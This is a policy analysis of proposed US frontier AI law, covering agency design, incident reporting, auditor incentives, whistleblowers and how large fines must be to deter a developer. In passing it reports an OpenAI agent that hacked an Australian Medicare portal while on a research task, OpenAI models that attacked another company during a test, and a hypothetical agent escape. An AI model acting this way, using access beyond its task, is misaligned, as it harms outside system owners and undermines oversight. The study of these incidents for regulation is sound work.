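The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill from March 2026, would have the commission write disclosure rules within a year. Developers would have to disclose how their models perform on questions about topics including biological and nuclear weapons. The commission would enforce these rules as it does its existing ones, for which the maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, with each day counted separately. If Alder left out a required exam score for 90 days,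 it could owe about $4.8 million.

The bill fits the commission's strengths because it deals with disclosure, but it would be a poor basis for catastrophic-risk enforcement because disclosure rules can't block the release of a dangerous model. It also covers subjects as varied as lending, elections and education, which would compete with weapons tests for the commission's attention. The commission would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that the law covered it before taking any enforcement action.

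### Delegation and the 737 MAX

Whichever agency Congress chose would know less about a new model than its developer. Regulators usually handle this by delegating part of the checking to the company's employees or to people it hires. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees when it certified the 737 MAX.

An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act on the FAA's behalf. At first the FAA delegated 28 of the airplane's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

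The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. Boeing originally let the software move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and bad readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

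Delegation put Boeing's employees in a difficult position. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure in their work for the FAA. But delegation doesn't explain the FAA's own decision after the first crash. The agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

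Delegation does not always fail. U.S. airlines had no major fatal crash from February 2009 to January 2025, while the FAA was delegating heavily. With MCAS, however, the FAA delegated work on a system it didn't understand well enough to check. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and by limiting what it can delegate on new safety-critical systems.

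An AI regulator would have some advantages over the FAA. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work outside the developer, although the developer would still choose and pay them. The strictest tier would probably cover only about five companies, so the government could afford a dedicated team of engineers for each. But an AI regulator would start without the detailed design standards and decades of accident records that the FAA could use to challenge Boeing. AI tests can also harm outsiders. OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test, whereas a plane under review mainly endangers its test crew.

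The administration may delegate more to industry than the FAA did. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration's task force may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Boeing's employees applied government rules, but an industry body that wrote its own rules and checked its own members would need a strong public agency to oversee it, and none exists yet.

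### The Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies

For most of the past century, Congress could have limited White House influence over the agency by making it a commission whose members the president could fire only for misconduct. The Supreme Court removed that option in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members in March 2025 because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld the limit.

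Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. Officials who use that power on the president's behalf must therefore answer to the president, who must be able to fire them. Writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in the government's name are uses of executive power. An AI safety commission that could penalize developers would do at least some of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its members too.

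Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. She also questioned why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. The Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) explains that Roberts relied on the founders' belief in keeping monetary policy free of political interference. A new AI regulator couldn't claim a similar history.

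The majority's argument has some force for AI. If a regulator ignores a warning and a catastrophe follows, voters should know whom to blame, and protecting commissioners from being fired makes that harder. But without that protection, a president can fire a regulator quietly, long before voters learn that anything is wrong.

### What independence Congress can still create

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require Senate confirmation, set a quorum, demand a supermajority for certain decisions and prescribe the procedures an agency must follow.

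These tools can backfire in an enforcement agency. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to act. The four-vote rule is meant to keep that party from acting alone, but if the president fires the other two members, the commission is one vote short and can't penalize anyone. An administration that opposed the law would welcome that result. Congress could avoid this by requiring four votes only to weaken a standard or close an investigation, and letting fewer members open a case.

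Congress could also require the agency by law to publish each model assessment within 30 days, apart from classified material. The president could still fire the director, but withholding a report would be illegal whoever held the job. Fees on developers could give the agency a steady budget without annual appropriations. The Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding outside that process in 2024. Congress could ask its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to examine the agency's work and report publicly. That office couldn't enforce the law, because the Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to an official it controls.

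State attorneys general are the most independent, because no president can fire them. Voters elect them in 43 states. Most lack the staff to evaluate a model, but they can bring a case based on a missed deadline or a false report. The Justice Department has many more lawyers and can prosecute crimes, but it doesn't write safety rules or test models, and the president can fire its leaders.

The July FRONTIER Act lets both the Justice Department and the states sue, which is one of its best features. But it pauses a state's case during a federal suit, which gives the department a way to protect a favored company. The House text lets the state resume its case if a court dismisses the federal suit without a binding decision on the merits. If the department agreed to a small penalty in a binding judgment, the state might never be able to resume its case. Congress could require a judge to hear the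 state's objections before approving such a settlement.

### The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary

Besides writing rules and licensing verifiers, the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could form expert panels on particular risks and exempt some companies by raising the law's thresholds.

The office would lack much of what an enforcer needs. The bill appropriates no money for it and gives it no subpoena power or right to inspect a developer's systems. The Under Secretary could issue regulations requiring more detail in incident reports, but if Alder's report looked incomplete, the office couldn't send investigators to find out what was missing. It also couldn't file its own lawsuits or suspend a model.

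The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The job could then be filled quickly, which matters because the first rules would be due within 180 days. A hostile Senate also couldn't undermine the law by leaving the post empty. But the bill sets no qualifications and no term of office. The Secretary could choose a lobbyist for an AI company, and could fire an effective regulator as abruptly as the White House removed Burns. The head of BIS, also an under secretary at Commerce, needs Senate confirmation, and this job seems to need as much scrutiny.

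Congress might try to protect the Under Secretary from being fired. The Supreme Court left open how its ruling applies to "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and whom a department head can appoint. But the Court had approved such protection mainly for officials with limited duties and no policymaking authority. The Under Secretary would write national rules for the industry, so courts would probably strike down the protection.

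Senate confirmation is therefore the better choice, with a named career official to run the office until the Senate votes. Commerce is still the most practical place for the office, because the government could lose some of CAISI's few experts by moving them to another department. Congress should keep the office separate from Commerce's export promotion, give it subpoena and inspection powers and a budget of at least $100 million, and have the Energy Department's laboratories run the classified weapons tests. A president who opposed the law could still fire the Under Secretary, so state attorneys general would need the right to see unredacted audit reports, a right the July text does not give them.

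## How violations would be detected

A developer has little reason to fear even a large penalty if nobody is likely to notice the violation. If Alder, the hypothetical developer with the biology exam, scored 63% but published 53%, an outsider reading the launch report couldn't tell. The government could find out in four ways: Alder could report it, an outside auditor could discover it, officials could inspect the company, or an employee could speak up.

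The U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July, the FRONTIER Act, relies mainly on developers' reports and outside auditors. Its deadlines are:

| Step | Deadline | Who must act | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | Any frontier developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
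| Audit compliance with the safety framework | Hire an auditor every year; publish within 30 days of receiving the report | Large developer | The public and officials, with redactions |
| Assess whether safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Licensed verifier | Under Secretary and developer, at the same time |
| Reply to the verifier's recommendations | 14 days after receiving the assessment | Very large developer | Verifier |
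| Give an opinion on that reply | 7 days after receiving it | Verifier | Developer |
| Summarize the findings and the opinion | 30 days after receiving the assessment | Very large developer | Under Secretary |
| Refer an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours after identifying it | Verifier | Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order |

If Alder's verifier delivered an assessment on 1 March, Alder would have to reply by 15 March, the verifier would have to give its opinion by 22 March at the latest, and the Under Secretary would have Alder's summary by 31 March. The Under Secretary would already have the full assessment, because the verifier must send it to the government and the developer at the same time. Alder therefore couldn't keep a bad report from the government, as it could under the White House accord, where the auditor reports to the company's board.

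### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Incident reports are the source of information that takes a regulator the least work, since the developer does the investigating. But the 72-hour reporting deadline starts running only when the developer learns the relevant facts, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report.

An incident in Australia shows how much time can pass before that clock starts. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed Services Australia,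 the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days after that.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government said OpenAI's agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In its email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. It offered to brief the agency's security staff.

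The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. Information Age found that the agency took five days to confirm the vulnerability, and that nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach.

If a 72-hour reporting deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. The deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. To do that, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents, keep the logs and review them within a set time. Keeping logs matters because OpenAI could hardly have found the breach in August without records from June. The July text requires developers to keep audit reports and the materials behind verifiers' assessments, but it has no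 general duty to keep agent logs.

It is also unclear whether the Medicare breach would have counted as a critical safety incident under the House bill. The most likely category is "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that the agent was still working on its assigned task and that staff could have stopped it at any time. The government would reply that a company has lost control of an agent if it takes weeks to discover that the agent has hacked a foreign government. Congress could avoid the argument by requiring developers to report any unauthorized access by a model to somebody else's computers.

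Even if the incident were reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell the Under Secretary but not Services Australia. The bill allows only officials who need to know to see incident reports, and it doesn't require anyone to warn the victim. Requiring developers to also notify the owner of the affected system, through a staffed security contact, would fix this.

### Why heavy penalties can discourage reporting

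An incident report can expose the violation that caused the incident. Suppose Alder's framework requires a daily containment check, staff skip it for 60 days, and an agent escapes. At the July text's maximum of $1 million a day, Alder could owe $60 million for the skipped checks. A truthful report of the escape would probably reveal them. If Alder hid the escape for a year, it could owe another $365 million for the missing report, but only if somebody found out.

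With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the escape would cost Alder an average of $42.5 million in penalties, which is less than the $60 million it would owe after reporting. Reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds about 14%. That figure changes with the rules:

| Rule | Penalty if Alder reports | Penalty if Alder hides the escape and is caught | Chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper |
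|---|---|---|---|
| July text, at its maximum | $60 million | $425 million | 14% |
| Double the penalty for skipped checks | $120 million | $485 million | 25% |
| Halve that penalty for prompt reports | $30 million | $425 million | 7% |
| Double the penalty for a missing report | $60 million | $790 million | 8% |

Doubling the penalty for the original violation would make Alder more careful about its checks but also more tempted to hide an escape. Leniency for prompt reports and heavier penalties for concealment both make reporting more attractive. The example leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which also discourage companies from reporting, and a regulator can't waive them.

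American aviation has two programs that offer leniency for self-reported violations. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can file a confidential report with NASA, usually within ten days. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty, provided there was no crime or accident and the pilot has a clean recent record. Under the other program, which covers airlines and other companies, the FAA can forgo a fine if the company discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and makes a lasting fix.

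The company program is the better model for AI developers. Congress could offer a fixed discount on the penalty to a developer that reported within 72 hours, gave a complete account and repaired the fault. Developers that broke the rule deliberately or repeatedly would not qualify. The July text sets no minimum for most penalties, so a judge could already be lenient with an honest developer. But Alder's lawyers couldn't promise that a judge would be, and Alder would have to decide whether to report within three days.

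Leniency for self-reporting need not encourage violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that if a violator who comes forward pays about what it would expect to pay on average by staying silent, it has a reason to report and no additional reason to break the rule. In Alder's case, with a 10% chance of discovery, that penalty would be just under $42.5 million. A much bigger discount would bring in more reports but weaken deterrence.

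The Medicare breach is a good test of how far leniency should go. Services Australia apparently didn't know about it until OpenAI's email, so a severe penalty for the breach itself could discourage other developers from searching their old logs. Penalizing the 29-day delay between documenting the breach and sending the email would encourage developers to report sooner.

### What auditors and verifiers could find

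The annual auditor could catch Alder skipping the exam that its framework requires. The July text gives the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Those limits help protect secrets from theft but make it harder to preserve evidence for a court. The bill should require annual auditors to describe in their reports any material limit on their access, as verifiers must.

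A large developer must "retain" an auditor every year, but the July text, like the White House accord, sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30 days for publishing the report begin only when the developer receives it. An audit could therefore take two years without anyone obviously violating the rule.

If the developer redacts the published audit, it must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Oddly, the U.S. attorney general, whose office would bring the case, can request only the redacted version. By contrast, both officials can demand the unredacted report and supporting materials for a verifier's assessment.

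Very large developers also need a federally licensed verifier. To get a license, an applicant submits a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will handle corrective action, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if, among other things, the plan was materially misleading, the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

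A verifier can lose its license for failing to report a danger, which gives it a good reason to deliver bad news. But the developer pays the verifier and, under the July text, may replace it after a critical report. The top tier has only about five companies, so a verifier might have just two clients of similar size and would lose half its revenue if one left.

The bill applies the same conflict-of-interest rules to annual auditors as Illinois does. The rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year probably still has a reason to be lenient.

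### Evidence from auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The state required certain factories to hire a certified private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they describe how they left the old system in place for one group and changed it for the other. For the second group:

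- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The engineers' measurements put the figure at 59%, so the auditors were missing nearly nine in ten violators. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating factory as compliant. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they really emitted.

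The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that certification alone is weak protection, since the dishonest auditors were certified too. Similarly, a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits in global supply chains, by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016), found that auditors reported fewer violations when the audited factory paid for the audit. That study compared existing arrangements, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the gap.

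The Gujarat result carries over only partly to frontier AI. The incentives are similar, because a developer also wants a clean report from somebody it pays, but the measurements are very different. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. Two honest verifiers could disagree about whether Alder's safeguards are adequate, and no comparable measurement could settle the disagreement. Repeat checks would work best for narrower facts, which a second team could verify by rerunning the biology exam or checking the access logs.

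Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while the United States might have five very large developers and three or four verifiers. A verifier could need months to understand a developer's systems, and frequent rotation would waste that knowledge. AI verifiers would work under more public scrutiny than Gujarat's pollution auditors did, which might make them more honest, but the experiment gives no estimate of how much.

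The payment reform should carry over fairly easily. Developers could pay into a fund run by the Under Secretary, who would assign each developer a verifier for a fixed term of, say, three years and pay the verifier a set fee. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but couldn't fire the verifier for a bad report.

The July text already allows something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary can use extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, and can ask a different licensed verifier to do them. But the bill doesn't require these checks. If the Under Secretary never ordered one, a lenient verifier would have little to fear until something went wrong.

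### Government inspection

Extra assessments are also the closest thing the U.S. House of Representatives bill has to an inspection power, and they apply only to very large developers. Without subpoena power, the Under Secretary couldn't compel Alder to hand over its testers' emails or make the testers answer questions under oath.

The Justice Department could get some of this evidence after suing, because each side in a federal civil case can demand documents and testimony from the other. But it would first need enough facts to write a plausible complaint. If Alder had published a false score and its auditor hadn't noticed, the department would have nothing to put in the complaint.

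The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and witnesses, and Congress established it by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks in a similar way, had no subpoena power and no basis in statute. In 2024 it published a critical report on a breach of Microsoft's email service, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating the Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

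More inspections don't always raise compliance much. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists and the regulator doubled the inspection rate for some factories by adding inspections chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been better than random selection at picking out the worst polluters, and the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

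An AI regulator would mainly need help choosing which of thousands of training runs, tests and agent logs to examine, since there are so few frontier developers to visit. Incident reports and tips from staff would be the best guide, so inspection powers would be much more useful alongside good reporting rules. A few random checks would still help, because a developer that knew which runs officials would examine could tidy those and neglect the rest.

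### Insiders and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may see problems that a developer leaves out of its reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The study could count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result.

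In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

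The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made staff more afraid to disagree openly.

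Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. A good whistleblower law would give a court or agency access to the documents and a test to apply.

California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not protect an employee who reports to one. The July House text has no whistleblower section, so it wouldn't stop a developer from firing someone for answering an auditor's or verifier's questions candidly. Congress should protect what employees tell auditors and verifiers as well as what they tell officials. Developers would still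 need to be able to dismiss someone who published model weights or the details of an unrepaired flaw, so the protection should depend on whom the employee told and what they disclosed.

The July text's confidential reporting channel covers only critical safety incidents. A false exam score isn't such an incident, so an Alder employee who knew about a false score would have no dedicated place to report it. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but only "may" review reports from the public, which would include employees.

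A separate Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would let workers who faced retaliation for reporting AI dangers or violations seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

Awards would give employees a financial reason to report violations. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Dyck and his colleagues found some evidence that awards encourage reporting. In health care, where insiders who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain part of the gap.

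On a $60 million penalty, an award at the SEC's rates would be between $6 million and $18 million, which might persuade even a well-paid researcher with valuable company shares to report a violation. With daily penalties, however, an employee who waited another month to report could increase the penalty by up to $30 million and their own award by up to $9 million. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI program would need the same rule, because a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm in that month.

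## How large a fine must be to deter a frontier developer

A fine deters a developer only if breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it earns. The economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) derives this condition by assuming that people commit an offense if they expect to do better that way than by obeying.

Suppose a violation earns a company G dollars, and p is the probability that the government discovers the violation, proves it and collects a fine of F. The company keeps all of G with probability 1 − p, and it is left with G − F with probability p. Its average profit from the violation is:

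(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF

Breaking the rule is unprofitable on average when pF is greater than G, so the fine must exceed G/p. If the government catches and fines one violator in ten, the fine must be more than ten times the gain. Officials must both notice a violation and win the case, and p is the chance that they do both. If they have an 80% chance of noticing and then a 62.5% chance of winning, p is 50%.

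The formula assumes the company is risk neutral, meaning it cares about the average result and not about how widely results vary. That is a fair description of shareholders who own shares in many companies. A somewhat lower fine would deter a more cautious company.

### Releasing a model 45 days early

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, has $50 billion in yearly revenue. It skips a required evaluation, releases its model 45 days early and earns an extra $10 million in profit on each of those days. It has a 50% chance of paying a fine.

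Alder gains 45 × $10 million, or $450 million, so the fine must exceed $450 million ÷ 0.5, or $900 million. A single violation at the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would cost Alder at most $45 million, a twentieth of the $900 million threshold.

| Rule | Most that Alder could owe | Average cost when p is one half | Value of p above which the fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| State cap, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | None |
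| $1 million a day, one violation | $45 million | $22.5 million | None |
| $1 million a day, five violations at once | $225 million | $112.5 million | None |
| $1 million a day, 21 violations at once | $945 million | $472.5 million | 48% |
| 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million | 30% |

In the first three rows, better detection wouldn't deter Alder. Even if it were certain to pay $45 million, it would still make $405 million from the early release.

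This differs from cases where the law already allows large fines but the regulator rarely imposes them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same kind of condition to India's data protection law, using invented but plausible numbers. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and a violator also loses 1 billion from reputational damage. A company would comply even if its chance of a breach and a penalty were only about 3%. The regulator's ability to detect violations matters most in that example, whereas for Alder the size of the fine has to change first.

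Prosecutors could try to raise the total fine by charging several violations. Skipping the exam might violate Alder's framework, make its launch report incomplete and lead it to withhold records from its verifier. But to reach 21 violations, prosecutors would have to split one decision into many charges, and a judge could reasonably object.

The daily count might also run beyond the 45 days if Alder never gave the exam, but at $1 million a day, the fine would take 900 days, about two and a half years, to reach $900 million. Delayed payment also makes a fine cheaper. If Alder can earn 10% a year on its money and pays two years after the violation, the fine has to exceed $1.09 billion to have the same effect as $900 million paid immediately.

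### How realistic the figures are

Alder's revenue is close to OpenAI's. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Its actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), or about $109 million a day. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.95 billion (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026), or about $184 million a day.

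An extra $10 million a day would be 9% of OpenAI's daily revenue or 5% of Anthropic's. But the gain in the formula is profit, and models are expensive to run. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter despite its rapid growth. If Alder kept 40 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing, it would need $25 million a day in new sales to gain $10 million. That is 18% of its daily revenue, which seems high for a minor update but plausible for a major new model.

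The gain could also be much larger than the sales from those 45 days. An early release may win customers who stay for years, or impress investors. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. If an early release raised a valuation of that size by 0.1%, the owners would gain $1.25 billion. When p is one half, the fine would then have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the release.

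So the $900 million figure is only an illustration. The conclusion that $45 million is too little is much firmer. If p is one half, a fine of that size would deter an early release only if the release earned less than $500,000 a day, which is less than 0.5% of OpenAI's average daily revenue.

### Taking back the gain or charging for the harm

Congress could let the government confiscate Alder's profits as well as fine it. Confiscation alone would not deter Alder, because half the time it would escape and keep $450 million, for an average profit of $225 million. With confiscation, the additional fine would have to satisfy F > G × (1 − p)/p, which in this case means more than $450 million. The total penalty would still have to exceed $900 million, with confiscation accounting for $450 million of it.

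The alternative is to base the fine on harm. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the ideal fine for a risk-neutral violator as h/p, where h is the harm and p is the probability that the violator is fined. The average fine then equals the harm, so a company breaks the rule only when it gains more than everyone else loses. The article also adds the government's cost of imposing the fine.

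Suppose Alder's early release creates a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $200 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, and the fine should be $4 billion. If the expected harm were only $100 million, the fine should be $200 million. Alder would then pay $100 million on average and make $450 million, so it would release early. On this theory it should, because society gains more than it loses.

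That reasoning works for a factory whose smoke does a known amount of damage, but it works poorly for a skipped safety evaluation, because the evaluation is how anyone would learn the expected harm. Alder shouldn't be able to decide by itself that the evaluation would have found an expected harm of $100 million. For this kind of violation, a fine that exceeds the developer's gain is a better minimum.

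However, fines based on gain can fail to deter if the court even slightly underestimates the gain, as Polinsky and Shavell (1993) showed in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*. If a violation earns $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, the violator still profits by $50, even if it did $200,000 of damage. Polinsky and Shavell simulated a million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100, and let the court misjudge both by up to a dollar. Under the negligence rule, social welfare fell 32% below the ideal when liability equaled the estimated gain, and less than 1% when it equaled the estimated harm.

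Most of that problem comes from setting the fine almost exactly equal to the gain, so the fine should be well above it. The federal law on insider trading already allows civil penalties of up to three times the profit. At that multiple, Alder could owe $1.35 billion on its $450 million gain. With p at one half, the fine would still deter Alder if the court estimated the gain at anything over $300 million, so the court could underestimate it by almost a third.

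### Fixed, daily, rising and proportional fines

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) says California's fixed $1 million cap on fines "may prove trivial" beside the revenues of the companies it covers. The cap can still be high enough to deter violations that save a developer little. If a developer would save $50,000 by filing a report late, a $1 million fine deters it whenever the chance of being fined is above 5%.

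Daily fines give a company that has already broken a rule a reason to stop. To make Alder stop, each day's fine would have to exceed $20 million, because Alder earns $10 million for each day it continues and the government collects only half the time. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order comes closer to being enough. Officials would be watching a company they had just ordered to stop, so p would be near one, but the fine alone would still only cancel out Alder's gain.

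Congress could also raise the daily fine the longer a violation lasts. If the fine started at $1 million and doubled every week, Alder would owe $633 million after 45 days and more than $900 million by day 50. But in the first two weeks Alder would owe only $21 million and earn $140 million, so a developer could still profit from a short violation. Higher fines for repeat offenses, as in New York's law, are useful against a company that habitually breaks small rules, but they do little to deter a single early release that wins the market.

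A fine set as a share of turnover adjusts to the company's size, and the government doesn't have to prove how much the violation earned. But the fine is only loosely tied to that gain. A rival with $5 billion in turnover that gained the same $450 million from a violation would owe at most $150 million under a 3% rule. Fines are also usually below the maximum. If the regulator typically asked for a third of it, Alder would expect to owe $500 million if caught and would go ahead.

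Fast growth creates another problem, because the EU AI Act bases its maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. MarketWatch put Anthropic's growth at 1,127%, so its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would produce a maximum fine of about $166 million, compared with about $2 billion for four quarters at the 2026 level. If the Commission reached a decision quickly, the fine could therefore be far too small for the company's current revenue.

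The best maximum for a serious violation would be three times the estimated gain or a set share of current turnover, whichever is higher. The turnover share would set the limit when nobody could prove the gain, and the multiple would allow a larger fine when a small company made a great deal from one release. The law would also need a method for judges to calculate the fine in an ordinary case, since a maximum only caps it.

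### The EPA's two-part penalty

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used such a method since the 1980s. Under the EPA's *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984), officials add two amounts:

- The **benefit component** removes what the violator gained by breaking the rule.
- The **gravity component** reflects how serious the violation was.

The benefit has to include what the developer gained by selling its model early, as well as what it saved on compliance. Suppose Alder's exam costs $5 million and Alder gives it 45 days late. EPA's rule of thumb values a delayed one-time expense at 5% a year, so the delay would be worth about $31,000. If Alder never gave the exam, it would save the full $5 million. Either amount is a small fraction of the $450 million Alder gained by selling the model early.

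Under the 1984 framework, when a company sells a product without required regulatory clearance, such as an unregistered pesticide, officials are supposed to estimate the net profit from the improper sales. That is harder than adding up the price of equipment a company failed to buy. EPA has a computer program called BEN for calculating delayed and avoided costs, but it concluded in a Federal Register (2005) notice that a similar program for illegal competitive advantage was infeasible. It judges those gains case by case.

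An AI regulator would also have trouble estimating what a developer gained from a violation, but it could use the developer's own forecasts if it had the power to demand them. Before a launch, a developer usually forecasts sales, and it may compare several release dates. Those forecasts are the best evidence of what it expected to gain, which is what matters for deterrence.

To set the gravity component of a penalty, EPA officials consider the actual or possible harm, how important the requirement is to the rules as a whole, whether the agency could get the missing information elsewhere, and the size of the violator. By these criteria, skipping a biology evaluation of a model is far more serious than submitting a badly formatted report.

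Officials then adjust the result for intent or carelessness, cooperation, past violations, ability to pay and anything else unusual about the case. They can normally use their own judgment to change the gravity component by up to 20% for intent and 10% for cooperation. Larger changes require unusual circumstances. Ignorance of the law is never a reason to reduce the penalty. These adjustments ordinarily don't affect the benefit component, so a violator that cooperates still gives up its profit from the violation.

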